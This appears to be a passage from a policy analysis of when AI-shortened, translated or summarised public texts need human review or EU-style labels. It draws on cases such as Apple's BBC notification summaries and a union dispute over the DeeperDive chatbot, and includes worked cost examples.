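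Pieces of text that are each accurate can be misleading when combined. Suppose the medical officer approves the sentence "This also applies to hospital staff" to follow "Wash your hands often". If the software puts it after "Most people can return to work after five days if they have no fever", hospital staff would read that they can return too, which may be wrong. The agency can prevent this by approving whole versions or by specifying which pieces must stay together. Google gives advertisers a limited form of the second option by letting them pin a headline or description to a position.

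Approved variants also go out of date. If the advice changes from five days to seven, the agency must withdraw every version that contains the old figure, including any that its software has stored but not yet shown. The method depends on the officer approving the actual wording. If they approve "any version under 50 characters that keeps the main point", they have approved an instruction to the software without knowing what readers will see.

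### Publishing first and auditing samples

The policy that takes the least work is to publish changes without individual review and have someone check a sample later. If the sample is random, this is also the only one of these policies that measures how often the software makes mistakes on real texts. A cinema that shortens thousands of film descriptions could learn a lot about the software's mistakes by checking 300 of them, and an occasional clumsy or inaccurate description would do little harm.

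Drug promotion in the United States works partly in this way. A company usually doesn't need the Food and Drug Administration's approval before it uses promotional material for a prescription medicine. It sends the agency a copy when the material first appears, and the agency examines some of this material afterwards. The agency doesn't choose what to examine at random, and companies normally review their own material before using it, so the example supports later auditing more as an addition to prior review than as a replacement for it.

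An audit comes too late for people who read a faulty text before the auditor did, such as a patient who has already gone back to work with a fever. For public-interest text in the EU, a substantive change would also still need a label, because a later audit doesn't count as review before publication.

### Weighing the cost of a review

The same change may need review in a health notice but not in a film listing, so it helps to compare the cost of a review with the harm it is likely to prevent. Let *p* be the probability that a change is substantive, *d* the probability that a review catches a substantive change, *L* the loss if a substantive change reaches readers, and *c* the cost of the review.

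Without a review, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With a review, the publisher pays *c*, and the expected loss falls to *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*, because the reviewer misses some substantive changes. The review is therefore worth its cost when:

> p × d × L > c

Suppose one change in 200 is substantive (*p* = 0.005), reviewers catch 60% of those (*d* = 0.6), and a review costs $2. If a substantive change would do $2,000 of harm, a review prevents an expected loss of 0.005 × 0.6 × $2,000 = $6, which is more than it costs. If the harm would be $200, a review prevents an expected loss of only $0.60, which is less than it costs. Review breaks even when the harm would be $2 ÷ (0.005 × 0.6), or about $667.

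Audience size alone can make this difference. If a faulty notice costs each reader an average of two cents, mostly in wasted time, the loss is $200 with 10,000 readers and $2,000 with 100,000. The agency should then review the change before sending it to the larger group, even though the wording is identical.

The rule also shows how much a gate can help. In the invented example of 1,000 changes, the gate flagged 61, of which 12 were substantive, and passed 939, of which 8 were. These are the break-even points if reviews still cost $2 and catch 60% of substantive changes:

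| Type of change | Probability that it is substantive | Review pays if the loss exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple spelling correction (assumed)** | 0.0001 | $33,333 |
| **Change passed by the gate** | 0.0085 | $391 |
| **Change flagged by the gate** | 0.197 | $17 |

If an error in a text would cost $200, the agency should review the changes that the gate flags and publish the others. If an error would cost $2,000, it should also review the changes that the gate passes. The gate then saves no reviews, but it may still help by pointing reviewers to the riskiest changes.

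The agency won't know these numbers precisely. If *p* could be anywhere from 0.001 to 0.02, the break-even loss could be anywhere from $3,333 to $167. An audit can narrow that range. The loss is harder to estimate, especially when it could include a death. An average also may not reflect the possibility that one software update damages fifty notices at once.

If reviewers caught only a third of substantive changes, as the doctors did with planted errors, the break-even loss would rise from $667 to $1,200. A publisher with careless reviewers should try to improve their reviews, for instance by showing them the deleted words, before it considers reviewing less.

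The publisher can also keep the approved version. If an error would cause a loss of $2,000, an unreviewed change has an expected loss of $10. A reviewed change costs $2 for the review, plus an expected loss of $4 from errors the reviewer misses. If the shorter notice is worth less than $6 to the agency and its readers, the best choice is not to shorten it.

The rule works only if *L* includes everyone's losses. The publisher pays for the review, but much of the harm falls on readers and some on the person whose name is on the text. A publisher that counts only its own refunds, fines and lost customers will review too little.

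### Consent to words under one's own name

Even a full count of losses may leave out the medical officer's consent. When the officer signs the health notice, they agree to have those words published as theirs. If the agency changes the words without asking, it attributes a statement to the officer that they didn't make. On this view, the agency has no right to use the signature without the officer's consent, so that consent shouldn't be weighed against $2 of a reviewer's time.

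This objection applies even when the new wording is accurate and useful. Suppose the software adds the sensible, harmless advice "Consider wearing a mask on public transport". The officer might still object, perhaps because they think the evidence is weak or because they don't comment publicly on masks. We wouldn't excuse a forged signature because the letter was well written. The Ohio reporters who withheld their bylines over unreviewed AI summaries were concerned about errors, but they were also refusing to let their employer put their names on text they hadn't approved.

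Publishers can reply that people have never controlled every word under their names. Newspaper editors cut stories and write headlines, and reporters accept this when they take the job. Officials sign letters their staff drafted. If contributors could veto every edit, a newspaper would struggle to publish on time, and most contributors wouldn't want the extra work.

That reply shows that people can consent to changes in advance, but not that they have consented to every change. A reporter who accepts editing by colleagues, whom they can question and persuade, hasn't necessarily agreed to rewriting by a model. The medical officer may agree to "edits for length" without expecting the software to drop the condition about fever. Advance consent means more if the officer has seen examples of the changes, knows the limits and can withdraw their name later.

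Consent therefore makes sense as a limit on the cost rule. The agency should first ask whether the named person has agreed to this kind of change, and weigh costs only if they have. Most typo corrections wouldn't need a new approval, since almost anyone would accept "receive" for "recieve". But the agency couldn't remove the fever condition from text under the officer's name just because a review would cost more than the expected harm.

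The medical officer's consent doesn't protect readers by itself, because the officer might agree to a change that is wrong. The reviewer may also be someone other than the named person. Another doctor at the agency could check the phone version competently, and under the European Commission's guidelines that would be enough for human review as long as someone held editorial responsibility. But that doctor can't consent for the medical officer. If the officer hasn't agreed to such changes and nobody can reach the officer in time, the agency can publish the checked version under its own name instead of the officer's.

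## Text rewritten for readers without individual review

When software shortens a notice before publication, the agency can have someone read the new version before releasing it, but it can't do this when software writes the text at a reader's request. For example, the agency's website might have a button labelled "Make this easier to read" that has a model rewrite the approved notice and show the result a few seconds later. Other buttons might translate the notice, summarise it or answer a question about it. Staff can review these texts only after the reader has seen them, and only if the software stores them.

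Reviewing every possible version in advance isn't realistic. An agency with 2,000 pages, three reading levels and ten languages would have 60,000 versions to check. At five minutes each, this would take 5,000 hours, and readers would never request most of the versions. The agency can only approve the system, by deciding which texts the model may use, what it may do with them and when it has to stop. News organisations were making such decisions years before they had language models.

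### Earnings stories written from templates

The Associated Press (AP), a US news agency, started to automate its reports on company earnings in July 2014. Software from the company Automated Insights put figures from a financial data supplier into sentences people had written in advance. AP went from about 300 of these stories a quarter to about 3,000. At first, journalists checked every story and reported errors to the developers. From October, AP published stories without anyone reading them first, with a note at the end to tell readers that software had generated the text.

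A very simple template might look like this:

> COMPANY reported a PROFIT/LOSS of AMOUNT per share, which BEAT/MATCHED/MISSED analysts' forecasts.

The template can produce six wordings, not counting differences in names and numbers. An editor can read all six and check the rule behind each choice, such as using "beat" only when earnings are higher than the forecast. A template with ten choices of three options each can produce 59,049 wordings, but the editor can still check the choices one at a time, as long as no choice affects the meaning of another.

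Templates fail when the data are wrong or when something happens that nobody planned for. In July 2015, an automated AP story reported that Netflix shares had fallen 71% since the start of the year. The price of a single share was much lower because Netflix had just split each share into seven, but an investor's holding had more than doubled in value. Developers can prevent a repeat of that error by adding a rule for share splits.

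Other failures are obvious to any reader. In 2023, Gannett, the newspaper company now called USA TODAY Co., paused its automated high school sport stories after several mistakes. One story, which Blaze News quotes, had placeholders where the teams' mascots should have been.

A language model has no list of wordings for an editor to read. With only two plausible options for each word, it could write more than a billion different 30-word summaries. A bigger problem is that it has no written rule to check. The template's use of "beat" depends on a comparison that somebody specified, but whether a model keeps the words "if they have no fever" depends on a calculation with billions of numbers, which no editor can inspect to predict the result. Developers can make a model give nearly the same answer whenever it gets the same text, which helps with testing. But the agency still can't foresee what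 the model will do with a notice that nobody has written yet, so it has to estimate the model's error rate from samples.

### What approving a system involves

Poynter's template for newsroom policies, *Our use of artificial intelligence in journalism* (2025), allows for AI text published without prior review, such as chatbot responses. Newsrooms that adopt it promise clear safeguards, training on verified material and regular monitoring by their editorial team. Each newsroom decides how strict these measures should be.

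Many publishers start by restricting the sources their tools can use. The Washington Post's chatbot answers only from the newspaper's own articles. Joey Marburger, an executive at the Post's technology arm, says in Straight Arrow's *News publishers hope to beat AI chatbots at their own game* that the developers gave it "a bias of not having an answer". Straight Arrow's reporters couldn't get it to invent anything, but when they asked the chatbot in an article about layoffs at Voice of America who first walked on the moon, it answered and linked to seven Post articles.

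That does no harm on a newspaper's website. On the health agency's website, a tool meant to simplify a notice about returning to work might advise a reader on whether their cough is serious. So the agency has to restrict the tool's tasks as well as its sources. Even then, approved sources don't guarantee a sound text. All the errors in the student essay experiment arose when the model was working from a text it had been given.

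Publishers also test their systems before launch. According to CJR's *Locally Sourced Chum* (2025), editorial teams at the Financial Times tested the paper's chatbot with "tricky questions". At the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, journalists checked possible answers from a chatbot about the 2024 European elections, and after its launch they randomly checked its answers to readers. The chatbot answered about 160,000 questions, and the deputy managing editor, Martin Schori, said there were no "hallucinations", or at least no complaints.

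Schori's qualification is important because people who ask a question usually don't know the answer, so they may not notice an error. Suppose one answer in 1,000 was wrong, and each person who got a wrong answer had a one in 200 chance of complaining. There would have been 160 wrong answers and about a 45% chance that nobody complained. The random checks are better evidence, though how much better depends on how many answers the journalists read.

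Some chatbot answers are unwelcome without being factually wrong. One reader asked Aftonbladet's chatbot who would be Gollum if the EU were the Fellowship in *The Lord of the Rings*. It answered the United Kingdom, because the country had left the EU. A fact-checker would find little to object to, but an editor might not want the newspaper to publish that answer.

If the medical officer approves a system for the health notice, the approval should cover a specific combination of model, instructions and source texts. A new version of the model may treat conditions differently, even if the supplier describes the update as an improvement. The agency would therefore need to repeat its tests after an update, just as it would review a notice again if the wording changed. The agency also needs someone with the authority to switch the system off, and the approved notice should stay available when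 that happens.

### Apple's summaries of BBC alerts

Sometimes the publisher of the original text has no say in the system. In December 2024, the BBC complained to Apple about an iPhone feature that used AI to condense notifications. The feature had combined three BBC News alerts into one summary, which falsely stated that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering a US health insurance executive, had shot himself. The parts about the other two stories were accurate. A few weeks later, another summary stated that the darts player Luke Littler had won the world championship, when he had only reached the final.

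BBC editors had approved the alerts and Apple had approved the feature, but nobody had approved the summaries, which the software produced on each phone from the alerts that had arrived there. A small icon marked the text as a summary, but the BBC's name and logo appeared with it. Anyone who didn't recognise the icon would reasonably have thought the BBC had written the sentence about Mangione.

Apple first promised to label its AI summaries of notifications more clearly. Then, in January 2025, it suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps and put those for other apps in italics. Later that year it brought news summaries back as an option, with a warning that summarising may change the meaning of headlines. The warning is accurate, but it leaves readers to check the original alerts, which the feature was meant to save them from reading.

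### Wikipedia's simple summaries

In June 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, announced a two-week trial of AI-written summaries for mobile readers who opted in. The summaries were meant to make articles accessible to people with different reading levels. Each would sit at the top of an article under a yellow "unverified" label, and readers would have to click to open it. Many of Wikipedia's volunteer editors objected strongly, and the foundation paused the trial within days.

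The volunteers had written and checked the articles together, although no single person approves the exact wording of a Wikipedia page. Foundation staff had approved the trial, but the volunteers had approved neither the system nor its summaries. Some feared that errors at the top of a page would damage the reputation for reliability they had spent years building. They also pointed out that articles already open with a summary written by people.

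Unlike Apple's icon, the "unverified" label made it clear that nobody had checked the text. The volunteers still weren't satisfied, because they thought unverified text didn't belong above their work. The foundation later said that it wouldn't introduce summaries without involving editors. Editors could be involved without reading every summary, for example by helping to choose the articles, set the tests and decide what error rate was acceptable.

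### DeeperDive in Ohio

Ohio reporters withheld their bylines in a dispute over a tool called DeeperDive, which summarises a paper's coverage and answers readers' questions, with links to the articles it used. The advertising company Taboola built it, and USA TODAY Co. used it on USA Today's website before adding it to its local papers.

The NewsGuild announced on 28 October 2026 that its members at the Akron Beacon Journal and the Kent Ravenna Record-Courier would withhold their bylines from stories featuring the chatbot for 14 days, including the November elections. The members also asked the company to pause the tool and follow its own AI policies, which the union says require a "human in the loop" before computer-generated content is published.

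The company's written rules support the union. The AI section of USA TODAY Network's *Principles of Ethical Conduct for Newsrooms* states that AI-generated content "should always be validated and confirmed by a human journalist". In *Trust Issues*, Dupré recalls that Gannett's executives publicly pledged in June 2023 not to publish AI content without human oversight, and says they broke the promise. When Gannett later put AI-written "key points" above some USA Today stories, it labelled them as reviewed by a journalist before publication, according to MediaPost's *Gannett Tries AI In Bullet-Point Article Summaries*. Journalists can't review DeeperDive's answers in this way, because it writes them while the reader waits.

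The union's statement includes no reply from the company, but company executives had defended the tool before it reached the local papers. Kara Chiles, a senior vice president, told Straight Arrow that people routinely audited the answers, that the tool told users when it couldn't give a complete answer, and that the company was open about the tool being a test version. Taboola told CJR in 2025 that it used a mix of automated and manual reviews. By both accounts, people supervised the system as a whole but did not review each text.

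USA TODAY Co. could argue that this is enough human involvement, or that rules for journalists who use AI in their own work don't apply to a product that readers use directly. The second argument has some basis, since the policy is presented as guidance for the network's journalists. But "always" is hard to reconcile with occasional audits. A reader in Akron who sees a summary on the Beacon Journal's website also has no reason to think a lower standard applies to it.

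In the union's worst example, from October, DeeperDive reportedly replaced a murder suspect's name with that of the reporter covering the case. This account comes from one side of the dispute, and the union doesn't reproduce the summary. Techdirt's *AI Sludge Local News Site Hoodline Falsely Accuses San Mateo DA* describes a similar error by an automated news site, which named a Californian district attorney as a murder suspect. The prosecutor's office had posted about a man it was charging, and the software seems to have joined the account's name to the start of the post.

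A simple check on names might not catch such an error. A program that only tests whether every name in the summary also appears in the article would miss it, because the reporter's name is on the article. Requiring the summary to include every name in the article would catch the missing suspect, but it would also reject most good summaries, which leave out minor figures. The check has to compare who did what, which is much harder.

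The union says its members have caught many other errors, but it doesn't say how many summaries they read, so we can't estimate how often DeeperDive makes mistakes. Even a low error rate might not satisfy the reporters. Ariane Lange, an investigative reporter at McClatchy's Sacramento Bee, which puts an editor's name on the AI versions of stories, told CJR that she often interviews families of people killed in traffic. She assures them that they can trust her, and then has to explain that her employer might feed their story to a chatbot.

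In mid-November, after the 14 days were over, the union's president, Jon Schleuss, was still urging publishers to focus on human storytelling instead of something so unpopular (interview quoted in Tameez, 2026, *How the U.S.'s biggest news union is fighting an AI onslaught*). More such disputes are likely. According to Aspen Digital, the New York Times is reportedly preparing to test AI summaries of its stories, which has already caused a rift with its editorial union.

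### When a text counts as published

In the EU, whether an unreviewed text needs a label depends partly on how many people can read it. In paragraph 131 of its guidelines, the European Commission treats a text as published if a fairly large, indeterminate number of unrelated people can access it, at the same time or one after another. Paywalled text can count as published, but a message to a small private group doesn't. Approving the system that rewrites the text doesn't remove the need for a label, because nobody has reviewed the text itself.

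Two of the Commission's examples are particularly relevant here. An AI summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision, displayed on the newspaper's website, needs a label unless a person has reviewed it. A news summary that a chatbot writes for one user, and that only this user can see, falls outside the duty. (The chatbot's provider has a separate duty to make sure people know they are dealing with AI.)

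The health agency's button falls between the two. If the agency stores one easy-reading version and shows it to everyone, that version is clearly published. If the software writes it at the first request and reuses it, later readers get the same text "successively", so it should count as published too. If the software writes a new version for each reader, the chatbot example suggests that no label is needed. If a reader uses a translation tool in their own browser, the agency isn't using an AI system.

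The same question arises with DeeperDive, leaving aside whether EU law applies to a local paper in Ohio. According to Chiles, most users choose a question that the tool suggests instead of typing their own. If the tool stores an answer and shows it to everyone who clicks on that question, that looks like publication. If it generates a new answer each time, every reader may get slightly different wording, and the newspaper could argue that each text has only one reader.

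That would be an odd result, because thousands of people would have read nearly the same summary on the same website. It would also reward publishers for choosing the method that is harder to check, since an editor can review and correct a stored answer but not one that disappears when the reader closes the page. A court might disregard the differences in wording and treat all the answers to one suggested question as a single publication. The Commission doesn't discuss this case, so a cautious publisher would label both stored and unstored answers.

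### Translation without a mark

The European Commission exempts AI translations from marking but not AI summaries. Its example of a translation that needs no label is one that a person has reviewed. Law firms' accounts of this differ, but the final text is clear on both points.

It is less clear whether a published translation needs a label if nobody has reviewed it. A publisher could argue that a faithful translation has the same meaning as the original, so the AI has not generated or manipulated anything in the relevant sense. The Commission seems to accept a similar argument for marks, but its example of a reviewed translation would serve little purpose if translations never needed a label. The example might be left over from the stricter May draft, but a regulator probably wouldn't accept that as a defence.

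The two duties then apply as follows to a text about a matter of public interest. The rows with human review assume that someone also holds editorial responsibility.

| Text | Provider must mark it | Publisher must label it |
|---|---|---|
| **AI translation, reviewed by a person** | No | No |
| **AI translation, published unreviewed** | No | Probably |
| **AI translation made for one reader on request** | No | Probably not |
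| **AI summary, reviewed by a person** | Yes | No |
| **AI summary, published unreviewed** | Yes | Yes |
| **AI summary made by a chatbot for one reader** | Yes | No |

An unreviewed translation may therefore carry only a label, while a reviewed summary carries only a mark. The label may be the only sign that software wrote the Spanish version of the health notice. If the agency translates the notice separately for each reader, the law may not require even the label.

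### Readers who need another version

Without an unreviewed version, many readers would have only a text they can't use. Someone who reads only Vietnamese can't understand an English notice, however carefully a medical officer checked it. People with dyslexia, limited schooling or a poor grasp of the language may give up on a long page that they could follow in a simpler form. Software can translate or simplify a page immediately, including the thousands of minor pages that no agency would pay someone to translate.

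General surveys probably don't measure this need well. In a Reuters Institute survey of nearly 100,000 people, cited by CJR, 27% were interested in AI summaries of news articles and 18% in news chatbots, while 34% chose none of the AI options or didn't know. Interest was higher among younger people and in some Asian and African countries. Most respondents could presumably read the original articles without much trouble.

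The readers who gain most from rewritten text are also the least able to notice errors in it. Someone who needs the Spanish version of a notice can't check it against the English one. Links to the original don't help such a reader much, and other readers seldom use them. A survey cited by Straight Arrow found that only 4% of people who use chatbots for news click through to the sources. Professionals can miss errors too. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026) mentions a New York Times article that quoted the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre using words he had never said, which came from an AI summary of his views.

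An agency can reduce the risk by reviewing the versions that readers request most often. Suppose readers make 100,000 requests a month, and 50 versions account for 80,000 of them. Reviewing those 50 at ten minutes each takes a little over eight hours, and the software can then show stored, reviewed text for four fifths of requests. DeeperDive's suggested questions would suit this approach because the publisher knows in advance what most users will click on.

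The other 20,000 requests would still produce text that nobody has read, often in languages that few staff understand. For a page about opening hours, that is probably better than nothing. For a page about medicine doses, the agency could block automatic rewriting and give the number of a telephone interpreter instead. Some readers would wait longer for an answer, but they could ask the interpreter to explain anything they didn't understand.

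## What readers must be told

Publishers in the EU often have to tell readers when AI produced a text that nobody reviewed. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required two notices that matter for text. People who deal directly with an AI system, such as a chatbot on the health agency's website, must be told that it isn't a person. A text on a matter of public interest must be labelled if AI generated or manipulated it, unless the exemption for reviewed text applies.

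The chatbot's provider is responsible for telling people, so an agency that builds its own chatbot must both tell them and label what it publishes.

### Telling people they are dealing with AI

In its guidelines, the European Commission counts any genuine two-way exchange as interaction, even a single question and answer, so the agency's chatbot qualifies. Automated translation tools don't, so a translation button needs no such notice, although the translated page may need a label. The Commission doesn't discuss buttons that simplify a page. They seem closer to translation than to conversation, since the reader can't ask them anything.

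The provider can leave out the notice if it is obvious that people are dealing with AI, but the Commission wants to limit this exception to cases where there is "almost no doubt". A public health website also serves children, older people and people who have rarely used a chatbot, so the provider can't rely on the exception. Most people know that chatbots exist, but the Commission points out that they may not recognise one when they use it.

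Providers can choose the form of the notice, within limits. One prominent notice at the start is usually enough. For health advice, the Commission thinks reminders during the conversation are likely to be necessary, though it warns that people stop noticing messages they see too often. A line in the terms and conditions isn't enough, nor is a hidden watermark, a vague name such as "assistant" or a general statement like "Services on this website use AI".

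AI agents that handle correspondence must disclose that they are AI and who they are acting for. If the health agency lets an agent answer its emails, each reply could start with "AI wrote and sent this message for the health agency."

### Replies that a model drafts and a person sends

In many organisations, a model drafts the reply and a member of staff sends it, as in the studies of doctors and patient messages. Paragraph 30 of the guidelines covers this arrangement. The duty applies only to direct interaction, and the European Commission doesn't count an exchange as direct if customer service staff merely use AI tools to help them communicate. When a service mixes AI answers with human ones, the AI answers need a notice unless people have "properly reviewed and sent" them as the main participants in the conversation.

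Suppose someone writes to the health agency to ask whether they can go back to work with a cough. A model drafts an answer. A nurse checks it against the agency's advice, changes a sentence and sends it. The nurse will also answer any further questions. The person is corresponding with the nurse, so no notice is necessary.

If the software sends the answer itself, and the nurse could have stopped it but didn't look at it, the person who receives it is dealing with an AI system. The Commission says that the mere possibility of human review must not be used to avoid the duty.

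The outcome is less clear if the nurse approves forty drafts in a minute, because the Commission doesn't define "properly" in this paragraph. Its standard for published text rules out quick sign-offs without engagement with the content, and it would be strange if a much weaker check were enough for personal health advice.

Paragraph 30 also doesn't cover software that changes the reply after the nurse has approved it. Correcting a typo surely doesn't make the nurse's letter a conversation with a machine, but the exception no longer fits very well if the software rewrites the answer, because the nurse hasn't reviewed what the person receives. For a single email, the easy solution is to make all automatic changes before the nurse presses "send".

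Under this rule, the provider has to design the system so that people get the notice when they need it, but it can't know how carefully a nurse at the agency reads the drafts. A cautious provider might build a tool that can only write drafts, or one that adds the notice whenever it sends a message by itself.

The nurse's reply doesn't need a label either, because the Commission doesn't treat private correspondence as published text. The person who wrote in may therefore never learn that a model drafted the answer. Under EU law, a doctor who carefully reviewed a draft and sent it unchanged also wouldn't have to label it.

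### Labelling text on matters of public interest

The duty to label published text covers subjects such as politics, public services, public health, consumer safety, the environment and economic or scientific developments that people might debate. The European Commission's examples include a weather institute's storm warning on social media, a lifestyle article that compares diets for a disease, and a listed company's reports for investors. The duty doesn't cover fantasy novels or advertisements that make no claims about matters such as health or safety, and it probably doesn't cover a listing of film times.

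A publisher can omit the label if a competent person has reviewed the substance of the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The maximum fine is the higher of €15 million and 3% of worldwide annual turnover, but the lower of the two for small and medium-sized companies.

Texts published before 2 August 2026 don't need a label, but a text that a model wrote in July and the agency published in August does. The Commission doesn't discuss old texts that software changes later. If the health notice went online in July and software shortened it in September, the short version would presumably count as a new publication.

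Article 50(5) requires the label to be clear and distinguishable, to reach people by the time they first encounter the text, and to meet the accessibility rules that already apply to the publisher. The Commission explains "clear" as noticeable and easy to understand, and "distinguishable" as easy to tell apart from everything around it. Readers shouldn't need special software or extra clicks to find the label.

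Some familiar American practices wouldn't meet these standards. The Miami Herald's bullet-point story had its AI disclaimer at the bottom, and AP put the note on its automated earnings stories at the end. By then, the reader has already read the text. (In the EU, the Miami story might not need a label at all, since McClatchy's rules require someone to review it.)

"First exposure" means each reader's first exposure, not the first time anyone sees the text. If the agency can foresee that many people will miss the beginning, for instance because a link takes them to a section halfway down, a label at the top isn't enough, and the agency should repeat it further down where possible. When another company distributes the notice, the agency should take reasonable steps to keep the label visible, such as requiring it in the contract.

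Article 50 adds no accessibility requirements to those already in EU law for websites, apps and other services. Where those requirements apply, an icon must have text that a screen reader can read aloud, because otherwise a blind reader would get the notice without the label.

### The code of practice

The Act doesn't prescribe what a label looks like, but the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) fills in many of the details. Six independent experts led the drafting, and the Commission published the final text on 10 June 2026 on its "Shaping Europe's digital future" website. Section 2 contains the rules for deployers, and Annex 1 contains the icons.

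Signing the code is voluntary. According to the law firm Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), the Commission found the code adequate on 8 July, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board endorsed that finding a day later. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply, although following it isn't conclusive proof. Those who don't sign must explain how their own approach meets the law, and may get more questions from the authorities.

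The European Commission (2026) lists 192 signatories to the deployers' section. They include Lufthansa, the National Bank of Romania, the jeweller Bulgari and several news sites, such as 15min and Delfi in Lithuania. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI appear only in the list for providers.

A label that follows the code must have the letters "AI" in capitals as its main visual element. Deployers can use the free EU icon or design their own. The letters must be in English unless national language law prevents it, so a Spanish reader will normally see "AI" even though the Spanish abbreviation is "IA". The drafters also tell signatories to consider readers' language skills, and that would be a good reason to add a few words in Spanish.

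For published text, the label can go above the text, near the headline or in a credits line at the beginning. If AI produced only one part, the publisher can label just that part. If the text is only a word or brief phrase and a label would make it hard to read, a notice beside it or at the start of the session is enough. This could suit a website that translates its menu buttons, but it doesn't clearly cover the phone version of the health notice, which is at least a full sentence.

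Section 2 also appears to contain a drafting mistake. Under the Act, a text needs a label if either review or editorial responsibility is missing. But the code defines the text it covers as text without review or control "and where no natural or legal person holds editorial responsibility", so both must be missing. Read literally, this would let the health agency publish unreviewed text without a label as long as it accepted responsibility for it. The Act and the guidelines clearly don't allow that, and a voluntary code can't override the Act, so a publisher that relies on the code's definition alone could break the law.

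Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, notes that the appropriate form of disclosure still depends on a case-by-case assessment, and expects uncertainty to last until authorities begin to enforce the rules. Under the final guidelines, which came out later, much still depends on the circumstances.

### An icon for text that a person approved and a model changed

The EU provides a plain "AI" icon and two versions that add the word "generated" or "modified". The extra word is optional, but in tests with users in several member states, the versions with it were clearer and easier to notice.

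Orrick reproduces the Commission's instructions for choosing between them:

- **"AI generated"** is for text that AI produced entirely, with no human-created elements or human editorial control apart from the prompt.
- **"AI modified"** is for existing, human-made content that AI partially changed.
- **The basic icon** is for text that AI helped to create, or for use with the publisher's own wording.

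The phone version of the health notice needs a label because software cut the condition about fever after the medical officer approved the model's draft.

"AI generated" doesn't fit well because the officer exercised editorial control over most of the wording. Even if that control no longer counts because the exemption has lapsed, the icon would suggest to readers that nobody had ever checked the notice. "AI modified" fits even less well because readers would wrongly assume that a person had written the original text, when AI had written it.

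That leaves the basic icon, whose description covers any text that AI helped to create. It is accurate but tells readers very little, so the agency should add its own explanation:

> **AI** Software drafted this notice and a medical officer approved it. Software later shortened it without a further check.

The following table applies the Commission's instructions to some other versions of the notice, all published without a review of the final wording.

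| How the text came about | Icon that fits best |
|---|---|
| **A model wrote all of it and nobody reviewed it** | "AI generated" |
| **The officer wrote it and a model cut one condition** | "AI modified" |
| **A model wrote it, the officer approved it and a model cut one condition** | Basic icon with an explanation |
| **The officer wrote it and a model summarised it** | Probably "AI generated" |
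| **The officer wrote it and a model translated it** | Unclear; the basic icon is safest |

The entry for summaries follows an example in PayTechLaw's *AI Act*, a legal blog's guide to the icons, which lists AI-generated news summaries under "AI generated". This is a little odd, since the content of such a summary comes from human-made articles. Neither of the longer labels quite fits a translation, because the model chose every word but the officer decided what the notice said.

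These difficulties come partly from how the code developed. According to the European Commission, the second draft removed an earlier distinction between AI-generated and AI-assisted content. The final icons bring back a similar distinction as an option, but their instructions don't cover a text that passes from a model to a person and back to a model.

Publishers may also have a copyright reason to prefer "modified" to "generated". PPC Land's *EU publishes free AI labelling icons ahead of August 2026 deadline* (2026) cites an analysis by the law firm Bird & Bird, which notes that "generated" may imply that a text has no human author, and copyright law doesn't protect such texts. "Modified" suggests that there is an author, so publishers that want to protect their articles may be tempted to use it whenever they can defend the choice.

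### Records for publishers that rely on review

A publisher that omits the label may have to show that it was entitled to do so. Under the European Commission's code, signatories other than media companies need a policy that gives the name, role and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility, and an overview of the procedures and staff that ensure review before publication. They don't have to record individual reviews.

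This keeps the paperwork manageable, but such records can't show whether readers saw the wording that the reviewer approved. If a regulator asks about the phone version of the health notice, the agency can produce a sound policy and a list of qualified medical officers, but neither will show that software removed a condition ten minutes after the officer signed off. To answer, the agency needs the approved version, the published version and the time of each.

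A practitioner's guide by Gianna Brachetti-Truskawa, summarised by PPC Land, goes beyond the code's requirements by advising publishers to record, before publication, who reviewed a text, when, and why that person was qualified.

### Rules outside the EU

A narrower California law, AB 3030, has applied since January 2025 to clinics, doctors' offices and other health facilities that use generative AI to write to patients about clinical information. The message must include a disclaimer that AI generated it and clear instructions for reaching a human, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's (2024) summary of the law.

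Those instructions let patients act on the warning. Readers learn from the EU label that AI was involved, but they don't have to be told whom to ask. The EU's requirement to publish contact details applies to publishers that rely on human review, so readers may have more trouble finding a responsible person for an unreviewed text than for a reviewed one.

The California Legislature's *California AB 3030* (2024) also exempts reviewed text. A message needs neither the disclaimer nor the instructions if a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" it. Unlike the European Commission, the legislature didn't say in this exemption that review must include checking the facts. The doctors in the Biro experiment would probably all have said that they had read and reviewed the drafts they sent, even those with errors.

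If software changes the message after the doctor has read it, no doctor has read the version the patient gets. The exemption does not directly address such changes, but the natural reading is that it no longer applies, at least when the change affects the clinical content.

China's measures for labelling AI-generated content took effect on 1 September 2025 and require both visible labels and hidden ones in the file. A visible label on a text can appear at the beginning, in the middle or at the end. People who post AI-generated text on a platform must declare it. The measures contain no general exemption for text that a person has reviewed. Providers can supply text without a visible label if the user asks for this and takes on the duty to label it.

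New York's FAIR News Act, as introduced, would require news organisations to have a person review AI-generated material before publication and also to tell readers when AI had substantially produced it. In the EU and California, by contrast, human review removes the need for a label.

| Rule | Required notice | Does human review remove the duty? |
|---|---|---|
| **EU, direct interaction** | The person is dealing with AI | Yes, if a person properly reviews the reply and sends it as the main interlocutor |
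| **EU, published text** | AI generated or manipulated the text | Yes, if someone also holds editorial responsibility |
| **California, AB 3030** | AI generated the message; how to reach a human | Yes, if a licensed or certified provider read and reviewed it |
| **China, labelling measures** | AI generated the content | No |
| **New York, FAIR News Act as introduced** | AI substantially produced the news content | No; review would be a separate duty |

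A publisher that operates in several of these places could follow the strictest rule everywhere and label all AI-written text, reviewed or not. The EU permits this, since publishers can always disclose more than the law requires, but people disagree about whether they should.

### Should reviewed text carry a label?

People who want reviewed text labelled can argue as follows:

1. Readers have an interest in knowing whether a person or a model wrote a text, quite apart from whether it is accurate.
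2. A reviewer's approval doesn't change who or what wrote the text.
3. Publishers should therefore tell readers about the model, whoever checked the text.

Readers do seem to care about where a text came from, but how much varies a lot from one text to another. A newspaper column presents its author's own thinking. If a model came up with the argument and the columnist merely agreed with it, many readers would feel misled, even if every fact was right. The same goes for a letter of condolence. Most readers of the health notice probably care much more about whether five days is correct than about who first typed it.

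The code offers some support for the argument. In its introduction, the European Commission explains that the label is meant to show that content has an artificial origin, not whether it is trustworthy. If so, the exemption is puzzling, because fact-checking a text makes it more trustworthy but doesn't change its origin.

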